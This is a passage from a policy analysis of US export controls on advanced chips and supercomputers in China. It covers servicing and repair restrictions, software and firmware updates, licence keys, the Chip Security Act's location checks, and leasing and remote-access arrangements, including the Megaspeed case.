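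Another part of the section requires Americans to get a licence to maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish foreign-made equipment at an advanced chip factory in China. The section has no equivalent requirement for supercomputers. An American can therefore repair a supercomputer at a Chinese weather centre with Chinese parts, as long as the work does not knowingly support one of the listed weapons or intelligence uses.

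That condition has some effect. BIS has publicly linked TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 to nuclear explosive activities, so an American who signed a contract to maintain either machine would find it hard to claim ignorance of the link. The gap is therefore widest for machines with civilian owners and mixed or unknown uses.

Copying the chip-factory rule would close only part of the gap. The rule exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a close partner country, unless owners from China or other arms-embargoed countries hold a majority. An American employed by a Japanese maintenance company could therefore keep working. The exemption does not cover the companies themselves, so an American computer maker would still need a licence to service the machine. The rule would also restrict Americans at Chinese repair companies, possibly including managers who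 never touch a server. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* reports that BIS defines "facilitating" a shipment as helping to bring it about, which can include a manager's decision to send an item.

### What Congress has authorised

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to control Americans' activities connected with certain foreign programmes. BIS listed these in a January 2021 rule: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical-weapon ingredients, missiles, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services. The list does not include supercomputers.

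Chip factories are also missing, but BIS brought them in by giving notice that work at these factories could support weapons of mass destruction. That reasoning applies at least as well to supercomputers, because weapons designers run simulations on them directly, while an advanced chip factory is several steps further from the warhead. BIS could probably issue a similar notice for supercomputers without waiting for Congress, though a company might challenge its application to a machine clearly used only for weather forecasting.

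In December 2022 Congress extended the authority over intelligence services to cover foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". In July 2024 BIS proposed rules that would use this authority to restrict American support for military users, organisations that assist them, and security and intelligence agencies. Under such a rule, the customer's identity could determine whether an American may service a machine, even without proof that it runs weapons simulations. A military university would be an obvious example of a customer this could affect.

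BIS had not adopted this part of the proposal by August 2026, when section 744.6 still mentioned only military intelligence. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule does not include it either.

Both the statute and the proposal concern Americans. The US government has much less direct authority over work by a Dutch or Singaporean engineer, and normally has to regulate it through an item subject to the EAR. The European Union's sanctions on Russia, by contrast, restrict technical assistance itself.

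### The longer dispute over chip-making machines

Governments have argued about servicing for longer in chipmaking, where the machines need more upkeep than computers do. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes engineers who work permanently inside Chinese factories. They come from ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. The engineers calibrate tools, carry out preventive maintenance and replace worn parts. The lasers in lithography machines, for example, wear out with use.

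US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing equipment at Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even for types of machine they can no longer sell there. This weakens the American restriction, and American companies resent it because servicing can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was producing fairly advanced processors for Huawei in 2023, the year after American engineers had to stop helping such factories. This is some evidence that withdrawing only American engineers does not stop production.

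The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would press allies to adopt the American restrictions within 150 days, with a possible extension. If an allied country does not act, the Commerce Department would have to require licences for servicing at the listed Chinese factories and refuse to grant them. The sponsors' summary, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim Ricketts Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, lists all the facilities of five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC.

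The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) shows how lawmakers might try to control foreign labour. It would require a licence for all servicing of relevant equipment at important Chinese chip factories, "including by clarifying" General Prohibition 10. It would cover foreign machines with any controlled American content, and it allows 240 days for diplomacy. However, General Prohibition 10 applies only where there is a violation, and there is no obvious violation involving a lithography machine that the Netherlands lawfully allowed ASML to deliver in 2019. BIS would have to explain why servicing that machine is unlawful, or Congress would have to state the ban directly.

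A similar clause for supercomputers would cover far more than the present US-person control, because it would apply regardless of the repairer's nationality. Allies would also object to it, as they have to the MATCH Act. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the Act "extremely ill-advised", and the Dutch trade minister travelled to Washington in December 2026 to lobby against it.

Those who expect a servicing ban to work point to how much maintenance chipmaking tools need. ChinaTalk cites experts who think China's most advanced factories could lose the use of the affected tools within a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances MATCH Act* quotes chairman Brian Mast as saying that without these machines and parts, China could not make its own chips, probably for years. According to The Next Web, the bill's ban on servicing installed machines would affect every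 advanced or nearly advanced chip factory in China.

ChinaTalk itself is more cautious. Most of the service engineers in China are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors, so Chinese factories could hire them when the foreign companies left. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, although Chinese suppliers might provide some lasers and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of other parts. Lithography machines as a whole remain a serious weakness.

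A servicing ban would probably hurt supercomputers less than chip factories. A factory may depend on a few lithography machines, each with parts that only one or two companies make, and a production line may stop because it lacks a single laser. A supercomputer contains thousands of nearly identical modules, so its owner can take parts from one server to repair another, or keep the system running with fewer modules.

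The bill's costs are clearer than its effects. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. ABC News reports that the investment research firm Morningstar estimated 5 to 7 billion euros, but thought ASML could redirect most of the demand to other customers. Neither figure separates service income from machine sales, although service income would be harder to redirect because the installed machines stay in China.

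By early December 2026, the bill's supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, and a vote was possible within days. Senator Ruben Gallego thought it was too broad and might have to wait for amendments, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### Independent repairers in China

A ban on foreign help would have little effect if Chinese companies could do the repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which American rules had barred Nvidia from selling or servicing there. One company in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room for testing them in simulated data-centre conditions. Another said it handled up to 200. The work included finding faults on circuit boards, repairing memory and replacing broken parts.

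These figures come from the repairers and describe capacity, so they may overstate the size of the business. Repairing 500 chips a month, or 6,000 a year, would cover every failure in a fleet of about 66,000 H100s at a failure rate of 9 percent, if all the broken chips were repairable. But some have dead silicon and must be replaced. Repairers who need a scarce component may also have to take it from a scrapped board.

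Reuters reported that a repair costs 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $2,800), or 5 to 9 percent of the $30,000 assumed earlier for a new H100. Nvidia told Reuters that running restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support was unworkable technically and economically. The customers evidently disagreed about older chips. Nvidia's warning may apply more to newer systems, in which dozens of chips share liquid cooling and dense connections, and repairs require more than a bench and spare boards.

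US law already restricts much of this trade. The repairers often work on smuggled chips, to which General Prohibition 10 applies, and an owner who hands over a controlled chip may also be making an unlicensed transfer. But American officials have little power to inspect a workshop in Shenzhen. An additional servicing ban would mainly affect companies that already try to obey US law, particularly foreign computer makers with customers in America. These companies may have the best diagnostic data and trained staff, so their withdrawal would still reduce performance and raise costs. It would also send more customers to the independent repairers, who would gain experience.

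### Vendor engineers as monitors

Until the 1990s, American officials often saw the vendor's on-site engineers as a safeguard. When they licensed a supercomputer for a sensitive destination, they could require a security safeguard plan that set conditions on where the machine stood, who used it and what programs it ran. India, for example, bought a Cray X-MP for weather forecasting in the late 1980s under strict conditions, after the US government had refused to sell it a more powerful model.

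Under the standard conditions in the export rules of the 1990s, the buyer had to post security staff at the computer, and the exporter had to station representatives there, or make them readily available, to guide those staff. The security staff supervised the machine around the clock, checked its usage logs daily and kept them for at least a year. They could inspect programs and stop a run that did not match the approved purpose. Licence applications also had to identify remote users, and each remote site whose users could run programs of their own choosing could need an extra plan.

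An engineer who came to repair a supercomputer could see whether its owner had moved it, enlarged it or let in unapproved users. A ban on servicing removes this source of information. The loss is greatest for lawfully supplied machines, because their owners have made commitments that an engineer can check. Under the January 2026 licensing policy, for example, the Chinese recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

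The old arrangement would be harder to run today. Supercomputers of the 1980s had few processors and few users, whereas a modern machine may run thousands of jobs a day, some encrypted or written by users in other cities. An engineer replacing a network card cannot tell whether a fluid simulation is for a gas turbine or a missile. The engineer's employer also has a commercial reason not to report a valuable customer.

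Hardware is easier to check than programs. An engineer with regular access can count the accelerators, compare their serial numbers with the licence and notice new racks, including any that take the machine over the legal threshold. A service licence could make support conditional on these checks and on prompt reports to BIS. The owner of a lawful machine would then have a reason to admit the engineer, because refusing would cut off the supply of spare parts. The condition would not affect a machine full of smuggled chips, because its owner would never invite the vendor in.

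## Software, firmware and technical advice

A supplier can support a supercomputer remotely by releasing new software, renewing a licence key or answering questions by telephone. US export law covers each of these activities in some circumstances, but it does not cover published code, which large machines now use for much of their work.

### The layers, and what happens without updates

Firmware runs on the component it controls. Drivers let the operating system, almost always Linux, use the chips. Communication libraries move data between chips, and AI frameworks such as PyTorch translate a researcher's description of a neural network into calls to the mathematical libraries.

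| Layer | Usual supplier | Typical updates | If updates end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Maker of the chip, server or switch | A few times a year | Known faults and security holes remain |
| Drivers | Chipmaker | Every few months | Newer libraries eventually stop working with the chip |
| Maths libraries | Chipmaker, with some open alternatives | Every few months | Old programs run, but new number formats and speed gains are missing |
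| Communication libraries | Chipmakers and universities, mostly as open code | Every few months | Large jobs may fail on newer network equipment |
| Job scheduler | Often Slurm, an open program whose developer Nvidia bought in 2025 | About two major versions a year | Jobs still run, but security holes remain |
| Monitoring tools | Chipmakers and open projects | Every month or two | Faults in newer parts are harder to find |
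| AI frameworks | Open projects, above all PyTorch | Every two or three months | Some new models will not run |

These layers keep working when their updates end, unless they depend on a licence key that expires. Problems build up over time because the layers depend on one another. A new version of PyTorch may need a newer maths library, which may need a newer driver. An owner stuck with an old driver can therefore be unable to run new programs, even if nobody has restricted access to them. This matters much more to an AI developer who wants to run next year's models than to a weapons laboratory that has used the same simulation code for decades.

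Good programmers can get round some of these problems by altering the open layers, but they cannot do this with firmware. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips run only firmware that carries the company's digital signature, so an owner cannot write a replacement. The supplier has more control over firmware than over any other layer, but an owner can often go years without updating it.

### Published code and controlled code

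Software is outside the EAR once somebody has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *Published*). *Publicly Available*, a guide from SLAC, an American national laboratory, explains that posting it on an open website is enough. Linux, Slurm and PyTorch all meet this test, so BIS cannot require a licence for them, even when the user is on the Entity List. The main exception is certain encryption software.

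Software that is free to download does not always count as published. Nvidia offers many of its drivers and libraries on a public website, but its terms limit who may redistribute them, so they less clearly qualify for the exclusion than Linux does.

The Commerce Control List's entries for software subject to the EAR include some tied to advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Most of these cover software for designing or manufacturing the hardware. An entry for certain programs with encryption functions can also cover software that an owner needs to run a machine. The related entries for technology, meaning technical information, can also cover how to use the hardware.

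BIS no longer allows most licence exceptions to be used for these items when they go to China or to companies headquartered there. But it still allows two parts of the Technology and Software Unrestricted (TSU) exception, according to the eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*. One part lets a supplier send the minimum software needed to operate lawfully exported equipment, as long as the software is in object code, the form that a machine runs and people cannot easily read. It also allows the minimum technical information needed to install, operate, check or repair the equipment, and training limited to that information.

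The other part covers bug fixes. Under the eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, a fix may go only to the party that lawfully received the original software, and it may not add to what the software can do. The second condition is awkward because suppliers commonly put fixes and new features in the same release. If a driver update closes a security hole and also speeds up matrix multiplication, the supplier needs a licence or a separate version with only the fix.

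A replacement chip for a lawfully imported Chinese supercomputer needs a licence, but a bug fix for the same machine's driver may not, because the supercomputer end-use control does not list software. The exception does not cover owners on the Entity List, such as the Shenzhen centre that runs LineShine. It also requires a lawful original export, so it does not cover owners of smuggled chips.

### Software keys

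Many commercial programs run only with a key, a string of characters that the supplier issues for a fixed period. Suppliers used to disagree about whether sending a renewal key was an export of the software or an administrative step. The Bureau of Industry and Security settled the question in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), effective December 2, 2024.

A key that unlocks software or hardware now has the same control status as that product. A key for hardware falls under the matching software entry on the control list, as Covington explains. A supplier's licence for the product also covers the key.

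Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of access information* (2024), a supplier may need a licence to renew a software key even if the customer already has the software. Suppose a Chinese research centre lawfully bought a cluster-management program with a three-year key in 2023, and BIS put the centre on the Entity List in 2025. The supplier would need a licence to send a new key in 2026, and without that key the program would stop when the old one expired. If the centre had bought a permanent key, the program would keep running and the supplier could withhold only updates and support.

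The rule does not apply to keys that unlock dormant features in a product already in use. For example, a chipmaker could sell a processor with part of its circuitry switched off and later charge to turn it on. According to the note on dormant features, such a change may alter the product's own classification. Covington reports that BIS asked for comments on how the two kinds of key relate.

### When advice is an export

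The EAR defines technology as information necessary for activities such as operating, installing, maintaining and repairing an item. It can take any form, including conversation, according to *Technology Definitions* from DTSA, the Pentagon's export-control agency. Berkeley Lab also counts manuals and anything a visitor can learn by looking at the equipment.

Under the text that JD Supra reprints, a person "releases" technology by letting a foreigner inspect something that reveals it, or by passing it on in speech or writing. This can happen in the United States or abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives the example of a supplier training a customer's engineers partly in the customer's building and partly in the United States. The place does not matter much, because the export happens when and where the engineers acquire the technology.

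For a Chinese supercomputer, these rules would work roughly as follows:

| Situation | Export of controlled technology? |
|---|---|
| On the telephone, an American engineer suggests restarting a server | Probably not, because this is general knowledge |
| The supplier emails an unpublished repair manual | Often yes, but TSU may allow it |
| The supplier puts the same manual on an open website | No, because it is now published |
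| The engineer logs in from California and reads the error records | No, if the engineer passes on no controlled information |
| The engineer then explains how to redesign the network for higher speed | Often yes, and probably beyond what TSU allows |
| A Chinese engineer studies unpublished chip designs at the supplier's office in America | Often yes, through inspection |

In a remote diagnostic session, most of the information usually flows from the customer to the supplier, which is not an American export. But if the engineer installs a diagnostic program or firmware update, that is an export of software, and the rules on software apply.

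An engineer can also repair a machine without explaining anything. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) includes a question from a company that wanted to send an engineer under instructions not to share any knowledge with the customer. It answers that "release" included applying abroad personal knowledge or experience gained in the United States. On that view, repair work was an export of technology even if the engineer explained nothing. The newer definition mentions only inspection and exchanges of information, so such an engineer now probably releases nothing. The earlier rule covered some foreign repair work that involved no parts, and the United States could write such a rule again.

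### The cut-off of chip-design software in 2025

The best recent test of a software cut-off comes from chip design. Engineers need software to lay out a modern processor, and most of it comes from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group. Together, the three companies had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market.

Covington notes that since December 2024 a supplier had already needed a licence for design software if it knew the customer would use it to design an advanced chip for production in China. In late May 2025 BIS went much further, sending the three companies letters that required licences for sales of design software to customers in China, with few distinctions between advanced and ordinary chips.

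Synopsys received its letter on May 29. It suspended its financial forecasts and told its staff in China to stop sales and new orders. Early reports had already sent its shares and those of Cadence down about 10 percent in a day. Synopsys earned roughly $1 billion a year in China, about 16 percent of its revenue.

China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, and in June the United States and China agreed to ease several of their restrictions on each other. BIS withdrew the letters on July 2, when Synopsys's had been in effect for 34 days, and the companies then restored access for their Chinese customers.

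Some effects outlasted the month-long interruption. In September, Synopsys said the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China, one of several reasons it gave for poor results, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. The interruption is weaker evidence about harm to Chinese designers, because many could keep using programs they had already installed, and it ended before most keys would have expired. Shares in Chinese suppliers of design software rose on news of the restrictions.

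The United States turned to software controls again on October 10, 2025, when President Donald Trump threatened export controls on all "critical software" from November 1 in response to further Chinese limits on rare earths. The threat lapsed when the two countries agreed on a truce at the end of the month.

The episode supports part of the case for software controls, because a few letters stopped a billion-dollar trade within days, while a ban on selling machines cannot stop the use of those already delivered. It also shows why such controls may not last. A cut-off imposed by letter is just as easy to give up in a negotiation, and when the supply of software depends on a deal about magnets, it is hard to persuade allies that the software is too dangerous to sell.

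### Whether to cut off updates

Updates give the supplier's government leverage over a machine's owner long after the sale, because the owner may still want new drivers. The government can also easily stop updates, since it only has to instruct a few companies, though these companies lose income and customers.

Software controls are easy to enforce only if each copy depends on a key or an account with the supplier. When a supplier posts the same driver for thousands of customers, any one of them can pass it to a user in Shenzhen within minutes. An owner who is cut off then loses some convenience and support but can still get the driver. Open-source code cannot be recalled once it is published. In October 2024 the maintainers of Linux removed about a dozen Russian developers from their list of maintainers because of sanctions, but people in Russia can still download and change the code.

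Security patches raise a different problem because they protect people other than the owner. In May 2020 intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe using stolen logins from universities in Canada, China and Poland. Several centres had to close their machines to users for days. Because researchers at Chinese and European centres work together, intruders can use a poorly protected Chinese machine to get into a European one. Microsoft accepted a similar argument in 2017, when it issued a free Windows XP patch to slow the spread of the WannaCry malware, three years after it had stopped supporting the system.

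The current bug-fix exception is a sensible answer to this problem. Congress or BIS could restrict new features for supercomputers of concern and still let their owners fix security flaws. Suppliers would have to produce versions with only the fixes, which would cost money, and some would probably stop supporting the machines instead.

American companies' main objection to a cut-off is that it would drive customers to Chinese software. Chinese developers have spent years writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving those programs to another chip is slow and expensive. Huawei offers a rival platform called CANN and an AI framework called MindSpore, and in 2025 it said it would open CANN's source code to attract developers. If CUDA updates stopped, these developers would lose one of their main reasons to delay switching.

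Huawei's phones are a precedent for restricting access to software. When American restrictions cut the company off from Google's software in 2019, its phone sales outside China collapsed. Huawei then built its own operating system, and by 2024 it was releasing a version that could not run Android apps. The restrictions therefore did serious damage for several years but also created a competitor. However, China was already trying to replace American software, so it is hard to know how much of this work would have happened anyway.

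Withholding updates seems most useful against new systems with closed firmware and keys that expire, and against owners whom BIS already wants to cut off completely. It would have little effect on an older machine that runs a fixed set of programs. A general ban on updates for China would have most of the drawbacks but would reduce the country's computing power by a rather small amount.

### Firmware that reports a chip's location

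Some lawmakers want to use firmware to find smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. One method would be to send a signal, or ping, between the chip and a trusted server at a known location. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) describes doing this through secure software or firmware and lists on-site audits and certifications by American companies as alternatives.

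A ping check relies on the limited speed of signals. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply:

maximum distance = speed of the signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in a Malaysian data centre, but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in air, the limit would be 600 kilometres.

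The check is less reliable near a border. A server in Hong Kong would need very precise timing to distinguish a chip in Hong Kong from one in Shenzhen. The check also fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device near the server. A chip that never replies may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or on a secure network with no outside connection.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, doubted that such checks would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.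 Foster has an interest in the checks being feasible, but the physics behind them is simple, though protecting the keys is harder.

The more serious dispute is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would add weaknesses to the systems the chips run. Any new function that answers outside messages can contain mistakes. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety lobbying group, replies that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. That limits the damage a hacked location check could do, but it also means that a smuggled chip would keep working after its owner blocked the signal. The government would then have to act against the people who diverted it.

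The bill has become more lenient during its passage. It originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, according to Legis1, a legislative tracking service, which also reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill 42–0. The version that the committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year and let the department choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler with notice of one could borrow or move chips before the inspectors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and surprise inspections would largely meet it. A June 2026 amendment, *Chip Security* (Huizenga, 2026), would begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms.

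On December 8, 2026, congressional leaders released the final text of the annual defence bill, which includes the Chip Security Act (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and reports that the House could vote within the week. Support had grown after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the smuggling case. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

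If the Act becomes law, it will mainly affect chips exported after its requirements begin. Chips already abroad could receive a location check only through an update, and owners with something to hide would not install it. Suppliers could make the check a condition of later drivers and support, which would give honest owners a reason to accept it. Chinese buyers may be less willing to do so. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such functions, but it would find this harder to deny if a location check were compulsory.

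## Leasing machines and whole data centres

A lease gives a customer exclusive control of specific machines, or of a data centre, without ownership. The lessor has the right to take back the whole machine, whereas a software supplier can only withhold updates. Companies lease computers for ordinary reasons, such as spreading the cost and avoiding the risk of owning outdated chips. But a lease can let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could sell it without a licence.

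### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who owns the servers | Whose building | Who controls the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment lease | Leasing company | Customer's | Customer |
| Sale and leaseback | Finance company that bought them from the customer | Customer's | Customer |
| Rented space (colocation) | Customer | Data-centre operator's | Customer |
| Dedicated cluster | Operator | Operator's | Operator keeps the hardware, customer runs the programs |
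| Building leased to one tenant | Usually the tenant | Landlord's | Tenant |

Under the EAR, shipping a machine out of the United States is an export whether the recipient buys or leases it, so a lease needs the same licence as a sale. The lessor may need further licences if the machine later goes to a new end user. Suppose a leasing company in Tokyo leases 100 servers to a Japanese carmaker, takes them back after two years and then leases them to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. The servers have not left Japan or changed owner, but the change of end user makes the handover a transfer (in-country), which needs a licence if the servers contain advanced chips.

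In a sale and leaseback, a company sells its machines to a finance company and immediately rents them back. This raises cash without interrupting the work. The arrangement probably isn't a transfer, because the same company keeps using the same machines for the same purpose. That may change if the company stops paying and the finance company takes possession.

A colocation operator supplies floor space, electricity and cooling. The customer brings the servers, so the servers' exporter has to check whether the customer may receive them. The operator can still break US law by housing servers it knows were smuggled, because General Prohibition 10 covers storage.

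How the controls apply to a whole data centre depends on what is in it. Renting an empty data hall in Malaysia to a Chinese company needs no American licence, although the tenant's supplier may need one to provide the equipment. If the landlord also provides the servers and hands over control of them, the contract includes an equipment lease, whatever the parties call it.

### The headquarters test

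Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, wherever those companies receive them. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Without it, a Chinese company could have received the chips through a subsidiary in a country to which exports needed no licence. The rule applies to leases as well as sales, because a Chinese lessee also receives the chips.

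For a year, exporters had some reason to doubt that the headquarters test still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had replaced the old licence requirements with a worldwide system, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. BIS has since confirmed that the test survived because it was older than the rule (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). Hamamoto (2026) warned Japanese exporters in *BIS Advanced Computing Guidance (May 31, 2026)* that the test covers far more transactions than most compliance teams assume.

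The test applies only outside the United States. If a Chinese company leases servers in Texas, the lease involves no export of hardware because the servers stay in the country.

It also depends on where companies have their headquarters, and owners can structure their companies to get around that. For example, a Singapore company owned personally by a Chinese citizen may have no Chinese parent company.

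### Where a lease becomes remote access

Dedicated clusters are the hardest arrangement to classify. Suppose an operator in Japan reserves 2,000 chips for one Chinese customer for three years. The customer has sole use of the chips, chooses the operating system and runs whatever programs it likes. The operator's technicians replace broken boards and control access to the building. For the customer, this is almost the same as leasing the equipment, except that it never possesses the chips.

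Accountants make a similar distinction between leases and services. Under the international standard IFRS 16, a contract contains a lease if it concerns an identified asset, and the customer directs how to use that asset and gets nearly all the benefit from it. If the supplier can readily substitute other equipment and would gain by doing so, the contract is for a service. Three years' exclusive use of particular racks would therefore often be a lease, while a promise of 2,000 chips' worth of capacity from a larger pool would be a service.

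The EAR contain no equivalent test. They define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, but the customer of a dedicated cluster uses the chips without receiving them. BIS's view that an on-site repair is not a transfer helps the operator, who also keeps possession of the hardware. The comparison is imperfect because a repairer, unlike the customer, does not use the machine for its own work.

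A deal in Indonesia shows how similar handing over servers and providing remote access to them can be. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after lining up a Shanghai AI company, INF Tech, as the customer. If Indosat had handed the servers to INF Tech, the headquarters test would have required a licence. Because Indosat kept them and INF Tech used them over a network, lawyers generally considered such deals legal.

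The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for many arrangements of this kind, but who has possession of the machines still matters below the rule's threshold, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If a Chinese company takes possession of 500 H100s in Japan, the lessor needs a licence, as it would for a single server. If the operator keeps them and the Chinese company uses them remotely, the new control does not apply unless the customer has enough other capacity at the same site or linked sites to reach the threshold.

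BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, from the remote-access control. A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent thousands of chips over a network to run such a system without a licence under that control, but leasing even one server containing the same chips would still require a licence.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

Between November 2023 and November 2026, operators outside China built clusters for Chinese customers on the understanding that remote use needed no licence. BIS has now cast doubt on that understanding.

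BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It adds that suppliers already need a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. "For" can cover more than shipments to those companies. An operator that orders chips to fill one Chinese company's contract arguably buys them for that company, even if they never leave the operator's building.

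BIS also counts some changes in a data centre's customers as transfers. If a data centre begins supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator "or other party making the transfer" needs a licence. A transfer already meant a change of end use or end user before this rule, so the government can argue that taking on such a customer was also a transfer in 2024.

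Lawyers dispute this account of the old law. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about past deployments as "significant but contestable". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. Wiley concludes that, before the new rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the hardware would have required a licence.

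BIS's later conduct mostly supports the lawyers. In October 2023 it put off action on chip rentals abroad, which would have been strange if the rule it was issuing had already dealt with them. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese company would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That condition would have added little if every large deployment for a Chinese company already needed a licence.

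Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked the power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote use, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links its passage to what many people saw as a gap in the agency's powers. BIS (2026) described the November rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with controls on physical shipments, which suggests that the two did not already match.

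The government's argument is strongest for clusters built to order and much weaker for ordinary cloud services. The 2009 opinion concerned the supply of computing capacity, which is plainly what a customer buys when renting an hour on an existing cloud. But if a Chinese company chose the chips, paid a deposit and signed a three-year contract before the operator placed its order, the operator looks more like a buying agent. Some earlier deployments may therefore have needed a licence.

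A court might not defer to BIS's reading. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule only if the reading reflects the agency's expertise and considered judgment and does not unfairly surprise the people it affects. Departing from a 2009 opinion could well count as an unfair surprise. BIS has also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. A defendant could therefore argue that the reading does not reflect BIS's expertise.

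BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, normally within five years of the violation, so the supplier of an unlicensed $100 million cluster could be fined up to $200 million. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a company that had relied on BIS's published opinions. If the original supply was unlawful, General Prohibition 10 could also restrict anyone who knowingly finances or repairs the machines.

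Operators that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". To apply, they must tell BIS about a deployment that it may consider unlawful, and the grace period is not an amnesty. It does suggest that the government is more interested in bringing these customers under licence than in punishing past conduct.

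### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the smuggling case, has affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. In Cotton (2025), a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton describes it as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company that he says belongs to the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* summarises a New York Times investigation of October 2025, which found that Megaspeed had obtained about $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors and had planned to buy another $3.2 billion of Nvidia systems. At $30,000 each, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, or fewer if the price included complete servers. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gives a higher figure, more than $7 billion, for sales to China connected with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. That figure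 may include sales through other companies.

The suspicions about Megaspeed have different legal consequences:

| Suspicion | Consequence if true |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips went from Southeast Asia to China | Unlicensed reexport, whoever owned the chips |
| The chips stayed abroad and Chinese customers used them remotely | Depends on the disputed reading of the old rules |
| Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China | Deliveries of advanced chips since November 17, 2023 needed a licence, wherever the chips went |

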